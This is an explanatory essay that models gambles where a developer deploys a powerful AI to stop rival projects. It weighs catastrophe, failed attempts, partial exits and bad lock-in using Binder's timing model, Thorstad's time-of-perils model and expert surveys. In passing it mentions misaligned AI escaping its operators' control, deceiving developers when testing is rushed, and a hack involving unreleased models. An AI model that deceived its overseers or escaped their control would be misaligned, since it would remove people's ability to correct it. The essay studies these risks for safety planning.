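# Risky bids for lasting AI safety that fail, half succeed or lock in a bad regime

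## What is the gamble, and what does the simplest case for it assume?

Some strategies for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) accept more danger now in exchange for lasting safety later. Suppose a developer or government has built a system powerful enough to stop every rival AI project, but its engineers cannot rule out that the system will act against them once deployed. If they deploy it and it works as intended, nobody can cause an AI catastrophe afterwards. If they wait, they can keep making it safer, but a less careful project may finish its own system in the meantime.

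The usual case for deploying the system is based on only two possible outcomes, disaster and rescue. But the system may also fail to stop the rivals, stop them for only some years, or leave the world under a regime that nobody can remove.

Two leading AI developers already face a milder form of the choice. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many of their staff no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some insiders want to keep future models inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones. Nobody in Mills's account proposes using a model to shut down everyone else's, but the account shows that holding back has dangers too. Unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack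 of the AI company Hugging Face, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### The terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) lists three ways to suffer such a catastrophe without early extinction. Humanity might never reach technological maturity, the stage at which its productivity and its control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. It might reach that stage in a dismally flawed form that it cannot repair. Or it might reach it with good prospects and then ruin them. One of the paper's examples of permanent stagnation is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A successful bid to stop all dangerous AI might create something uncomfortably close to that.

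Lock-in means that a state of the world, such as a regime or a set of values, is very likely to persist for an extremely long time. It can be good or bad.

Background risk is the danger per year of staying in the present situation, and transition risk is the one-off danger of the step meant to end that situation. Much of the literature calls them state risk and step risk. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that only background risk builds up with time. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because the period is longer. Transition risk arises when the step begins, and taking the step more slowly does not generally change the risk.

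The gamble is meant to reach a secure state, in which existential risk is very low and stays low, and good futures remain open. The philosopher Toby Ord calls a place where the risk "is low and stays low" existential security. According to *what is existential security*, a forum post on Ord's term, the yearly risk need not be zero, but it must either keep falling indefinitely or be extremely low and roughly stable. Even a small constant risk adds up, since at 0.1% a year humanity has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand.

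A pivotal act is an action, usually with powerful AI, that decisively raises the chance of a good long-run outcome. *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, gives the example of a limited AI that prevents anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence. It also compares the situation to dealing cards until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a bad one. A card that raises the share of aces that are red from 10% to 90% is pivotal, even though the dealing continues. So a pivotal act can succeed without making the world secure. Arbital even counts a temporary block on hostile superintelligences as the nice case.

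The last term is the baseline, the expected value of not taking the gamble now. (An expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.) The baseline includes both the background risk of waiting and the chance of reaching safety later by another route. It is never risk-free. Bostrom (2026) makes this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by describing the choice as one between different risky trajectories.

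### Binder's model

In 2021, Damon Binder built a very small model of when to deploy. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan (2026), applies a version of the model's central condition to proposals for slowing down AI developers.

Let d be the background risk of extinction per year and r the transition risk, here the chance that a superintelligent system launched today is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Humanity achieves its full potential if the system is aligned and goes extinct if it is misaligned. Binder's only aim is to make the good result as likely as possible.

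For that result, humanity has to survive until the launch at time t, and then the launch has to go well:

chance of a good future = S(t) × (1 − r(t))

Here S(t) is the probability of surviving until t, which shrinks by the fraction d every year. Waiting lowers S but also raises 1 − r, as long as safety research makes progress. Delay helps while the proportional growth rate of 1 − r is higher than d, and the best time to launch is when the two rates are equal.

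Now suppose that d is constant and that r shrinks at a steady rate k. In a year r falls by roughly k × r, so 1 − r grows by the fraction k × r / (1 − r). This equals d when

r = d / (d + k)

Binder illustrates the formula with d = 0.1% and k = 10% a year, which gives a threshold of about 1%. Suppose a developer's system carries a 20% risk today. Delaying by a year raises the chance of a good launch by about 2.5% in relative terms and adds 0.1% in background risk, so the developer should wait. It should keep waiting for about 30 years, until the risk has fallen to 1%. The overall chance of a good future is then 96%, compared with 80% for launching immediately.

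The condition compares this moment only with the next one, so, as Binder notes, it holds only locally. If safety research is stuck this year but a breakthrough is likely in ten years, waiting can still be right. This problem does not arise if progress is steady.

More strangely, the model implies that humanity should always launch eventually, however dangerous the system, if background risk never drops below some fixed minimum. Such a risk would eventually kill everyone, so any chance of escaping it is better than waiting forever. But this conclusion depends on the model's assumption that humanity has no way to become safe without launching. If background risk began at 0.1% and fell by 2% a year, the total risk over all future time would be only about 5%. Anyone who also considered that future a good one should turn down a launch with a 20% risk.

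### How much the inputs matter

The table below applies the formula to other numbers. Each cell gives the highest transition risk at which launching is better than waiting.

| Background risk per year (d) | Safety progress k = 2% a year | k = 10% a year | k = 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 33% | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 71% | 33% | 9.1% |

Binder's 0.1% is illustrative but not arbitrary. Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had examined the matter typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%, or between 0.1% and 0.2% a year if spread evenly. Those totals include the danger from machine intelligence itself, so they are a poor measure of the risk of leaving one particular AI switched off. A developer would want to know how likely somebody else is to cause a catastrophe while it waits. If it thinks reckless rivals are close behind, it may put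 d at 5%, and under the model it should then accept a one-in-three risk. Much of the disagreement about such gambles is probably about d.

The rate of safety progress is even less certain. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. In Gan's own scenario, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger, more than ten times Binder's pace. A one-year pause at the start then adds a little under 2% in risk while it lasts, but lowers the total chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. This is not evidence that research works so fast, because Gan chose the rate to reproduce those two percentages, which are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The small risk added during the pause is more instructive. It results from pausing early, while the model already in use is still fairly harmless.

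The 75% figure for r is a high estimate. Gan also cites 25% from the forecasting group Samotsvety, for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5–10%. These numbers are not all for the same event, and none is for a particular launch, but all are well above 1%. On Binder's illustrative values, humanity as a whole should wait.

### Why a self-interested actor moves sooner

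Most actors care more about their own survival, or that of their descendants and ideals, than about humanity's, and many events could destroy a government without destroying the species. Binder suggests that a government under threat of nuclear war might put its own background risk near 1% a year, even in fairly peaceful times. With k still at 10%, the government's threshold rises to about 9%.

In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 20%, this government launches after 8 years instead of 30, which is the right choice by its own standards. But humanity still faces a background risk of only 0.1%, and the earlier launch lowers its chance of a good future from 96% to 90%.

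Binder concludes from this that safety research can do harm. A new technique might bring the transition risk down to 8%, which is low enough for the government to launch but much too high for everyone else. Economists call this risk compensation, where people use a safer thing more dangerously. The standard example, which *Notes on risk compensation* takes from a 1975 study by Peltzman, is that drivers largely offset the benefit of safer cars by driving worse. In Binder's model, however, the technique does harm only if the government would otherwise have held off until its circumstances improved, say because the threat of war faded, and would then have waited for the risk to fall to 1% like everyone else. If the government's situation never changes, it will launch at 9% sooner or later, so a technique that lets it launch at 8% today does no harm.

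Self-interest can also favour restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading and a lagging country, each of which chooses between safety and racing. Pausing is a country's best response once the risk of catastrophe exceeds that country's own threshold, regardless of how it feels about the rest of the world. This result requires that a country can regard ruin as worse than losing the race. The paper uses a risk estimate of 15%. Binder's nervous government would also wait at 15%, and would go ahead only if it put its own background risk at about 1.8% a year or more. The two models are therefore compatible, since selfish actors tolerate more risk than humanity should but also stop when the risk is high enough.

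### Two assumptions

Binder is open about two simplifications that do a lot of work in the argument.

One assumption is that a failed attempt does little harm. In the model, every launch ends in either triumph or extinction, but Binder argues that this is less restrictive than it looks. Suppose the attempt takes effect with probability q and otherwise leaves everything as it was. Score a good future as 1 and extinction as 0, and write V for the baseline. Trying is then worth q(1 − r) + (1 − q)V, which is more than V exactly when 1 − r is more than V, so q doesn't affect whether the attempt is worthwhile. This result depends on a failed attempt leaving everything as it was, but a developer that has tried and failed to shut down its rivals has at least shown them what it intends.

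The simplest case also assumes that every success is worth the same. Binder sets aside the possibility that some good outcomes are much better than others, and leaves out futures with suffering on a vast scale. This approach has a respectable precedent in Bostrom's maxipok, a rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. That may be good enough for choosing among charitable causes, but it seems much too coarse for a bid to take control of the world's AI, because an AI can do exactly what its operators want while the operators want something bad, or while the danger from other projects continues. Gan makes a related simplification in the main model, where the danger ends once AI surpasses the top human experts, and treats continuing danger in an appendix.

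Without these assumptions, an attempt can end in five ways. The worst lasting regimes would count as existential catastrophes on Bostrom's definition, but they are a separate outcome here because they could be better or worse than extinction.

- Catastrophe: the attempt itself causes human extinction or an equally final loss, for instance because the AI escapes its operators' control for good.
- Failed attempt: the bid does not reach the secure state, but humanity is alive and the future is still undecided.
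- Partial exit: the danger becomes smaller without ending, or ends only for a time, as when one actor gains an incomplete monopoly on advanced AI.
- Bad lock-in: a regime or a set of values becomes permanent and leaves the future much worse than it could have been.
- Secure state: existential risk is very low and stays low, and good futures remain open.

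## How do failed, partial and bad outcomes change the expected value?

We can compare the five outcomes on a common scale where extinction is worth 0 and the secure state is worth 1. The baseline, B, is the value of declining the gamble on this scale. If B is 0.6, declining is as good as a 60% chance of the secure state and a 40% chance of extinction.

With only two outcomes, the gamble ends in catastrophe with probability c and otherwise reaches the secure state. It is then worth 1 − c, and it pays when

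c < 1 − B

With B at 0.6, a developer should accept up to a 40% chance of catastrophe. That is alarming, but it follows from the low value placed on waiting, which leaves the developer with less to lose.

The other three outcomes take some of their probability from the secure state. Each one therefore lowers the value of the gamble by its probability times its shortfall from 1. If p is a branch's probability and v its worth, with F for the failed attempt, P for the partial exit and L for bad lock-in, the gamble pays when

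c < 1 − B − p_F(1 − v_F) − p_P(1 − v_P) − p_L(1 − v_L)

In an example with invented numbers, the developer thinks its attempt has a 15% chance of failing and leaving the world somewhat worse off than before, an outcome worth 0.5. It also sees a 15% chance of a partial exit worth 0.7 and a 10% chance of a bad lock-in worth 0.1. These outcomes lower the highest chance of catastrophe it should accept from 40% to 19%. The failed attempt takes off 7.5 percentage points (15% × 0.5), the partial exit 4.5 points (15% × 0.3) and the lock-in 9 points (10% × 0.9).

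The lock-in might also be worth less than 0, for instance if the regime kept vast numbers of people in misery. A value of −1 would make it as much worse than extinction as the secure state is better. The lock-in alone would then subtract 20 points, and the limit would fall to 8%.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

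| Change to the example | Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Baseline 0.5 instead of 0.6 | 29% |
| Baseline 0.7 instead of 0.6 | 9% |
| Lock-in worth −1 instead of 0.1 | 8% |
| Lock-in twice as likely (20%) | 10% |
| Failed attempt twice as likely (30%) | 11.5% |
| Partial exit twice as likely (30%) | 14.5% |
| Failed attempt worth 0.3 instead of 0.5 | 16% |
| Partial exit worth 0.5 instead of 0.7 | 16% |

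The limit is most sensitive to the baseline, moving one point for every 0.01 change in B. It is much less sensitive to the worth of a branch, because the formula multiplies that worth by a fairly small probability. A developer that expects 0.7 from the partial exit and gets 0.5 has misjudged the limit by only 3 points.

Lock-in is the exception because the worth of a lasting regime has no lower limit on this scale. A failed attempt cannot be worth less than 0 if the future is still open and better than extinction on average, which limits how much it can reduce the expected value. If a lasting regime is worth −1, each extra percentage point of probability lowers the acceptable catastrophe risk by two points, and a 14% chance of such a regime rules out the gamble even if the gamble could never cause extinction. If the probability stays at 10%, a worth of −1.8 also rules it out.

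### Better or worse than the baseline

Measuring each branch by its shortfall from 1 shows how much catastrophe risk the developer can afford. It can mislead about whether a particular branch is bad news. For that, the useful number is the branch's distance from B:

gain from the gamble = sum over all outcomes of p × (v − B)

Suppose the chance of catastrophe in the example is 10%, which leaves 50% for the secure state. The secure state then contributes +0.20, catastrophe −0.06 and the lock-in −0.05. The failed attempt (−0.015) and the partial exit (+0.015) cancel, so the gamble beats waiting by 0.09.

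So the partial exit, which took 4.5 points off the limit, favours trying. A developer that hoped for lasting safety but got an incomplete monopoly would still be better off, at 0.7, than if it had done nothing. This depends entirely on the baseline value of waiting. If that were 0.75, the same partial exit would be a loss.

A failure that returns the world exactly to the baseline adds nothing to the attempt's expected value, which agrees with Binder's point that such a failure cannot change whether to try. Adding a 15% chance of this harmless failure to the two-outcome case lowers the limit on c from 40% to 34%, but only because the attempt now takes effect 85% of the time, and 40% of 85% is 34%. When the attempt does take effect, the developer can still accept a 40% risk.

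The baseline B should be estimated as carefully as the gamble's branches, because an error of 0.1 in B changes the result about as much as doubling the chance of lock-in. One way to make that error is to count lock-in against the gamble but not against waiting, which makes the gamble look worse than it is. Suppose the developer got its 0.6 by estimating the chance that humanity survives if it waits, but in a tenth of all the futures that follow from waiting, humanity survives under a bad lasting regime, imposed by somebody else and worth 0.1. The baseline is then 0.51, and the limit in the example rises from 19% to 28%.

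The inputs are also linked, because a failed attempt returns the developer to roughly the situation it was trying to leave. So anyone who becomes more hopeful about waiting should usually become more hopeful about what follows a failed attempt. If B rises to 0.7 and the value of a failed attempt rises to 0.6, the limit is 10.5% instead of the 9% in the table. This link slightly reduces the effect of the baseline B, but B is still the most important input to estimate accurately.

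### When to launch, if successes differ in worth

Binder's timing rule can allow for successes of unequal worth with one more factor. Let w be the average worth of the outcomes in which the launch does not cause a catastrophe. The developer then wants to choose the launch time t that maximises

S(t) × (1 − r(t)) × w(t)

with the survival chance S and the transition risk r as before. In the example with a 10% chance of catastrophe, the gamble is worth 0.69 in total. Dividing by the 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe gives a w of about 0.77.

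Waiting now pays as long as

growth rate of (1 − r) + growth rate of w > d

where d is again the background risk and both growth rates are proportional ones. If w never changes, its growth rate is zero and Binder's rule comes back untouched. This is odd at first sight, since it means that a developer whose successes are worth only 0.5 on average should launch on the same day as one whose successes are all perfect. But a constant w shrinks the value of every possible launch date by the same proportion, so the best date stays where it was.

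A low w can still mean that the developer should never launch. Binder's patient developer, who waits about 30 years, has a 96% chance of a good future. If good futures are worth 0.5 on average, the plan is worth 0.48, and anyone with another route to safety worth 0.6 should take that instead.

Things change when waiting improves w. Suppose w grows at a rate g each year, and r shrinks at a steady rate k as in Binder's version. The highest transition risk at which to launch becomes

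r = (d − g) / (d − g + k)

With a background risk of 1% a year and safety progress of 10% a year, Binder's threshold is 9.1%. If w also improves by 0.5% a year, the threshold falls to 4.8%. If w improves by 1% a year or more, there is no threshold, and the developer should keep waiting even if its system carries no risk of catastrophe.

A small cut in the chance of lock-in can raise w by 1% a year. In the running example, a year spent on better controls over who can command the system might reduce the chance of lock-in from 10% to 9% and raise the chance of the secure state by one point. This raises w by 1.3%, enough to justify the year's delay at a background risk of 1%. If the lock-in is worth −1, the same change raises w by 3.4%. At Binder's own background risk of 0.1%, cutting the chance of lock-in by less than a tenth of a point would justify a year's delay. The usual question is whether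 the AI is safe enough yet, but on these numbers a launch can be premature even if it is.

The argument does not justify waiting forever, because w cannot exceed 1. If w starts at 0.77 and grows by 1% a year, it reaches 1 in about 27 years, and diminishing returns would probably end that growth much earlier.

Delay can also lower w. A developer two years ahead of its rivals may be able to stop them all, but if it lets them catch up, it may get only an incomplete monopoly. Worse people may also replace those who control the system. If w falls by 1% a year, the threshold in the same example rises from 9.1% to 17%, and the developer should launch sooner.

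Waiting also carries a risk that d leaves out. Binder's model includes only extinction as a danger before the launch, but a rival might launch first and create a world that is merely worse. Let h be the yearly chance of this, and let u be the value of the rival's result as a fraction of what the developer could get by launching today. The rival then adds h × (1 − u) to the background risk. A 4% yearly chance of a result half as good adds 2 percentage points, which in the example raises the threshold from 9.1% to 23%. If the developer thinks its rival would do just as well, the rival adds nothing to the background risk, so a developer's opinion of its rivals' values can matter as much as its opinion of their engineering.

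### What forecasters have estimated

To put real numbers into the formula, a developer would need separate probabilities for extinction, for other permanent losses and for the milder branches. Most published forecasts don't separate them. Many people in the field quote a "p(doom)", their probability that AI ends in disaster, but some of them mean literal extinction and others include more, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a collection of such estimates, finds that people are answering at least four different questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether humans will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly.

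The largest surveys deliberately combine extinction with permanent subjugation. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the exact wording and the answers. The group that ran the survey repeated it in December 2024 and published the results as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

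A few sources define extinction or collapse more narrowly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament with AI experts and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in forecasting contests. In a follow-up the next year, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics argue with each other for eight weeks. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports a personal estimate that Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, gave in September 2026.

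| Source | Date and respondents | What counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globaia | 2022, superforecasters and AI experts | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% and 3% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | April–May 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse caused by AI by 2100 | Medians 0.12% and 20% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | The same 22 people | Extinction, a halved population or very low well-being caused by AI within 1,000 years | Medians 30% and 40% |
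| Grace and colleagues | 2023, 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Globaia on the AI Impacts survey | December 2024, survey of 1,580 AI researchers | The same, no date | Median 10% |
| Axios | September 2026, Evan Hubinger | Extinction within a decade | Over 10% |

Secondary accounts can easily leave out a survey's definitions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one result of the 2023 survey as a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4% within 100 years, although the question also covered disempowerment. The distinction matters a good deal in the formula. A 10% chance of extinction lowers the expected value of an otherwise perfect future by 0.10, while a 10% chance of a disempowerment worth −1 lowers it by 0.20. The same chance of a disempowerment that leaves humans comfortable might lower it very little.

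Some respondents in the follow-up would probably agree with the last part. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, but the researchers add that not every participant would see this as bad. The probability that humans lose power and how bad that would be are therefore separate inputs to the expected value, and forecasting one doesn't help estimate the other.

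The definitions also don't properly cover bad lock-in. Rosenberg and colleagues define an unrecoverable collapse as the world economy staying below a trillion dollars a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. A permanent tyranny over eight billion people would stay above both thresholds, so it would not count. Their wider set of outcomes includes such a regime only if AI misalignment, accidents or misuse push human well-being below 4 out of 10. It does include a halved population, even though humanity might recover from that in a few centuries.

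The wider set is still the best available sign that the narrow estimates leave something out. The two groups disagree by a factor of more than 150 about the probability of catastrophe by 2100, but they nearly agree on the probability of something terrible happening within 1,000 years. Rosenberg and colleagues changed the definition and the deadline together, so the medians don't show how much of the increase comes from each. The sceptics spread their probability fairly evenly over the thousand years, which suggests that the longer deadline explains much of the increase in their estimates.

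The evidence on lock-in itself is of expert concern, which is weaker than a probability estimate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three areas, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Power centralization was picked by 23.5%, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. But the share of experts who worry about an outcome is not its probability, and power can become very concentrated for five years without staying that way.

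The choice of respondents may matter as much as the wording. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered nearly the same question as the researchers in the 2023 survey and gave a mean of 50.5%. Asking AI models instead does not help. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers to the survey question from 241 models by 33 developers, but warns that the answers probably echo the training data, including published polls of experts.

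These figures describe the world as a whole, including the possibility that somebody takes such a gamble, so they bear mostly on the baseline rather than on the chance that one particular gamble goes wrong. Suppose the concerned group's 20% is the only thing that can go wrong if the developer waits. B is then 0.8, and the gamble in the example is a bad idea even with no chance of catastrophe, because its other three branches already lower its expected value by 0.21. Raising the values of the failed attempt and the partial exit along with the baseline, to 0.7 and 0.9, makes the gamble acceptable again, but only up to a 5% chance of catastrophe. To get B down to 0.6, the developer must be much more pessimistic about waiting than most of these forecasters, or give real weight to bad outcomes other than extinction.

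The same forecasts imply very different answers about when to launch. Spread evenly over the years, the AI experts' 3% is about 0.04% a year, the concerned group's 20% is about 0.3%, and Hubinger's 10% in a decade is about 1%. With safety progress of 10% a year and a constant w, the highest acceptable transition risks are 0.4%, 3% and 9.5% respectively. All three limits err in favor of launching, because the forecasts include danger from the launch itself.

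### Why the dangers rise together

Changing one input at a time, as the table of examples does, helps show which inputs matter. But it is a poor guide to what happens when circumstances change, because the same change in circumstances can make several branches worse at once.

Haste can make catastrophe, partial success and a bad lock-in all more likely. A developer in a hurry may skip tests that would have shown that its AI was deceiving it, which raises the chance of catastrophe. It may also secure its computers poorly, so that a rival steals the system and the developer gets only part of the monopoly it hoped for. And it may never settle who can give the AI orders, which makes a bad lock-in more likely. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies write that society may need to buy time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but that intense competition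 keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. This work would guard against all three outcomes.

One bad outcome can also lead to another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that probability estimates must distinguish between extinction, the permanent loss of civilisation and irreversible disempowerment. But it also describes how institutions that depend on AI may be less able to protect people from a catastrophe, and how the disruption after a catastrophe can speed up the loss of human control.

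Haste can turn a worthwhile gamble into a bad one. In the original example, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, well below the limit of 19%. If haste makes every bad or middling outcome 50% more likely, the chance of catastrophe rises to 15%, which is still below the original limit. But failed attempts, partial exits and lock-ins also become more likely, and this lowers the limit to 8.5%, well below the new chance of catastrophe.

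Averaging too early can cause a similar error. Suppose the developer thinks its launch is equally likely to be careful or rushed. A careful launch has a 5% chance of a lock-in worth 0.6, and a rushed one has a 15% chance of a lock-in worth −0.4. The average probability is 10% and the average worth is 0.1, as in the original example, where the lock-in reduced the expected value by 9 points. But here the worse lock-in is also the more likely one, so the reduction is 11.5 points. The developer has to calculate the loss in each scenario before averaging.

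Nobody seems to have good numbers for how strongly the branches are correlated. The Forecasting Research Institute presumes that its own questions on AI are not independent, but says it does not know how closely they are related.

A more powerful system is less likely to fail at stopping rivals, but it is also a better tool for ruling the world. Suppose extra power cuts the chance of a failed attempt from 15% to 5%, and those ten percentage points are split equally between the secure state and bad lock-in. The gamble's expected value then rises by only 0.005 if lock-in is worth 0.1, and falls by 0.05 if lock-in is worth −1.

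The baseline, B, may also change, depending on why the developer is rushing. If it is only impatient, B stays the same and the rushed gamble is still not worth taking. If reckless rivals are close behind, waiting is more dangerous too, so B falls. Lowering B from 0.6 to 0.5 in the rushed example raises the limit back to 18.5%, so the 15% chance of catastrophe looks acceptable again. But a failed attempt would put the developer back in the same race, and a partial exit would leave some of those rivals still competing. Subtracting 0.1 from the value of each of these outcomes lowers the limit to 14%, just below the 15% risk, so the gamble is again not worth taking.

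## What is gained if danger falls but does not end, or later returns?

The example so far used an invented value of 0.7 for a partial exit. The true value depends mostly on how long the improvement lasts. The philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* contains a model, built on an earlier one by Toby Ord, that makes this value easy to calculate. Thorstad uses the model to question whether reducing existential risk is as astronomically valuable as many philosophers believe, but it also applies to a gamble on AI.

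### The time of perils

Suppose that every century is worth the same, that humanity faces the same extinction risk r in each of them, and that nothing has value after extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The first one therefore contributes 1 − r on average, the second (1 − r)², and so on forever. The sum is

value of the future = (1 − r) / r centuries

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth 4 centuries. At 1% it is worth 99, and at 0.1%, 999.

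A partial exit that permanently lowers the danger can therefore be a great improvement and still fall far short of safety. Cutting the risk from 20% to 2% raises the value of the future from 4 centuries to 49, but that is only about a twentieth of its value at 0.1% risk.

Temporary protection is worth much less than lasting protection. If someone cuts the risk by a fraction f for this century only, the gain is exactly f centuries of value, whatever the initial risk. Halving the risk gains half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A higher initial risk means more danger to remove but a shorter expected future to protect, and the two effects cancel. Even removing all danger for three centuries adds only three centuries of value if the old danger then returns.

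The picture changes if the danger is going to end anyway. Many people who think that existential risk is high today also believe that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In Thorstad's version, humanity faces the risk r for N centuries and a much lower risk forever after. The chance of getting through is (1 − r)^N, so

value of the future = (chance of not getting through × value of permanent danger) + (chance of getting through × value of the safe future)

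With a 20% risk for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, humanity has a 64% chance of getting through, and the future is worth about 641 centuries. Reducing today's risk is now much more valuable, because it raises the chance of reaching the safe period. Thorstad calculates what it is worth to cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. The results, in centuries, are:

| Risk per century after the perils | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
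|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The value falls sharply towards the right because humanity will probably die in some later dangerous century even if it survives this one. If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, the chance of surviving 20 centuries is about 1%. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving, but the second will almost certainly die and might do better to make the remaining time pleasant.

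So much depends on whether the danger will end soon. Thorstad examines several reasons to expect this and finds none of them convincing. Humanity might grow wiser, but the people who hope for this give few details. Greater unity would have a limited effect, since a nation with 5% of the world's population would have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk if it merged with all the others. Leopold Aschenbrenner has used a model of economic growth to argue that richer societies will spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that the model assumes risk comes from consumption, when the main risks come from new technology. Settling other planets would mostly protect against natural disasters, and Ord puts natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for all risks.

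Thorstad explicitly sets aside the argument that AI itself could end the peril, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity capable of managing existential risks. The gamble is a bet on this outcome, so his scepticism doesn't extend to it. If anything, his doubts about the other routes to safety make waiting look worse.

### If safety is temporary

Suppose a developer takes the gamble and it works for a while. Its AI stops all rival projects, and the risk drops from 20% a century to 0.1%. But each century there is a 10% chance that the arrangement breaks down, perhaps because a rival catches up, and the risk returns permanently to 20% a century.

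Let S be the value of the future at the start of a safe century. Humanity survives that century with probability 0.999, which adds one century of value. After that it has a 90% chance of another safe century, where the future is worth S again, and a 10% chance of being back in the old danger, where the future is worth 4. Therefore

S = 0.999 × (1 + 0.9 × S + 0.1 × 4)

Collecting the terms in S gives 0.1009 × S = 1.3986, so S is about 13.9 centuries. This makes sense because an arrangement with a 10% chance of breaking down each century lasts about ten centuries on average, and the dangerous period afterwards adds another four. If the arrangement could never break down, the future would be worth 999 centuries. The next table shows the values in between.

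| Chance per century that the old danger returns | Value of the future in centuries |
|---|---|
| None | 999 |
| 0.1% | 502 |
| 1% | 95 |
| 10% | 13.9 |
| 50% | 6.0 |

Making the safe period safer adds little value when the period is this short. Reducing its risk from 0.1% to zero raises the value only from 13.9 to 14.0 centuries, whereas reducing the chance of a breakdown from 10% to 1% raises it to 95 centuries. On these numbers, the developer should put its effort into making the arrangement last. However, an arrangement built to last is also harder to get rid of if it turns out badly.

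Temporary safety looks even worse compared with permanent safety if life improves over time. Thorstad also considers a version in which the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one, the hundredth a hundred times as much, and so on. The future is then worth (1 − r)/r². In this version, permanently reducing the risk from 20% to 0.1% multiplies the value of the future by about 50,000, compared with 250 without growth. A respite of ten centuries would miss nearly all of this gain, because most of the value comes much later.

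Yet even the modest gain from 4 centuries to 13.9 seems to justify an enormous risk. If the gamble causes extinction with probability c and otherwise produces this temporary safety, it beats waiting as long as

c < 1 − 4/13.9 = 71%

So a developer could accept a 71% chance of killing everyone in return for about a thousand years of safety, followed by the same danger as before. Most people would think this conclusion is wrong. The calculation undervalues waiting because it assumes that, without the gamble, the danger stays at 20% a century forever. Humanity would then have little future to lose, so even a very risky bet on a longer one looks good.

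Let the dangerous world have its own way out. Suppose that in each century it survives, humanity has a 10% chance of finding a route to permanent safety, worth 999. If D is the value of waiting, then

D = 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 × D + 0.1 × 999)

which gives a D of about 288 centuries. This is still a gloomy baseline, since humanity reaches safety in only 29% of cases. But it is enough to remove the strange result. If the developer's regime blocks the search for a way out while it lasts, and the search resumes when it breaks down, temporary safety is worth about 295 centuries. That is barely more than waiting, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 71% to about 2%.

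The regime might instead let the search for a permanent solution continue at the same pace. The safe period is then worth about 664 centuries, because humanity can search without a one-in-five chance of dying each century. The acceptable risk rises again, to 57%. So the main benefit of a temporary monopoly is the work people can do under it, and a developer that plans only to hold its rivals back would miss most of the benefit.

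On the scale where the secure state is worth 1, a respite is worth 0.014 if permanent danger follows, 0.30 if there is a way out that the regime blocks, and 0.66 if the search continues. The 0.7 in the earlier example is therefore reasonable only for a partial exit that people use well.

### Does the danger wait?

Centuries are a clumsy unit for AI, where a lead may last only a few years. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extends the model for the research group Rethink Priorities. It uses years instead of centuries and lets the risk follow any path:

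value of the future = sum over all years of (chance of surviving up to and including that year) × (value of that year)

The value of an action is the difference it makes to this sum. That difference depends on how much risk the action removes and how long the effect lasts, which Muñoz Morán calls its persistence. A law restricting the computing power available for AI might persist for five years, until a new government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years.

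In a worked example, humanity faces a risk of about 0.22% a year for a century, or 20% in total, and 0.01% a year after that. The calculation stops after 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the first five years is then worth about as much as 29 years of the world at its present value. The gain is this large because the danger falls by itself after the first century, so a world that survives until then also gets the long safe period that follows.

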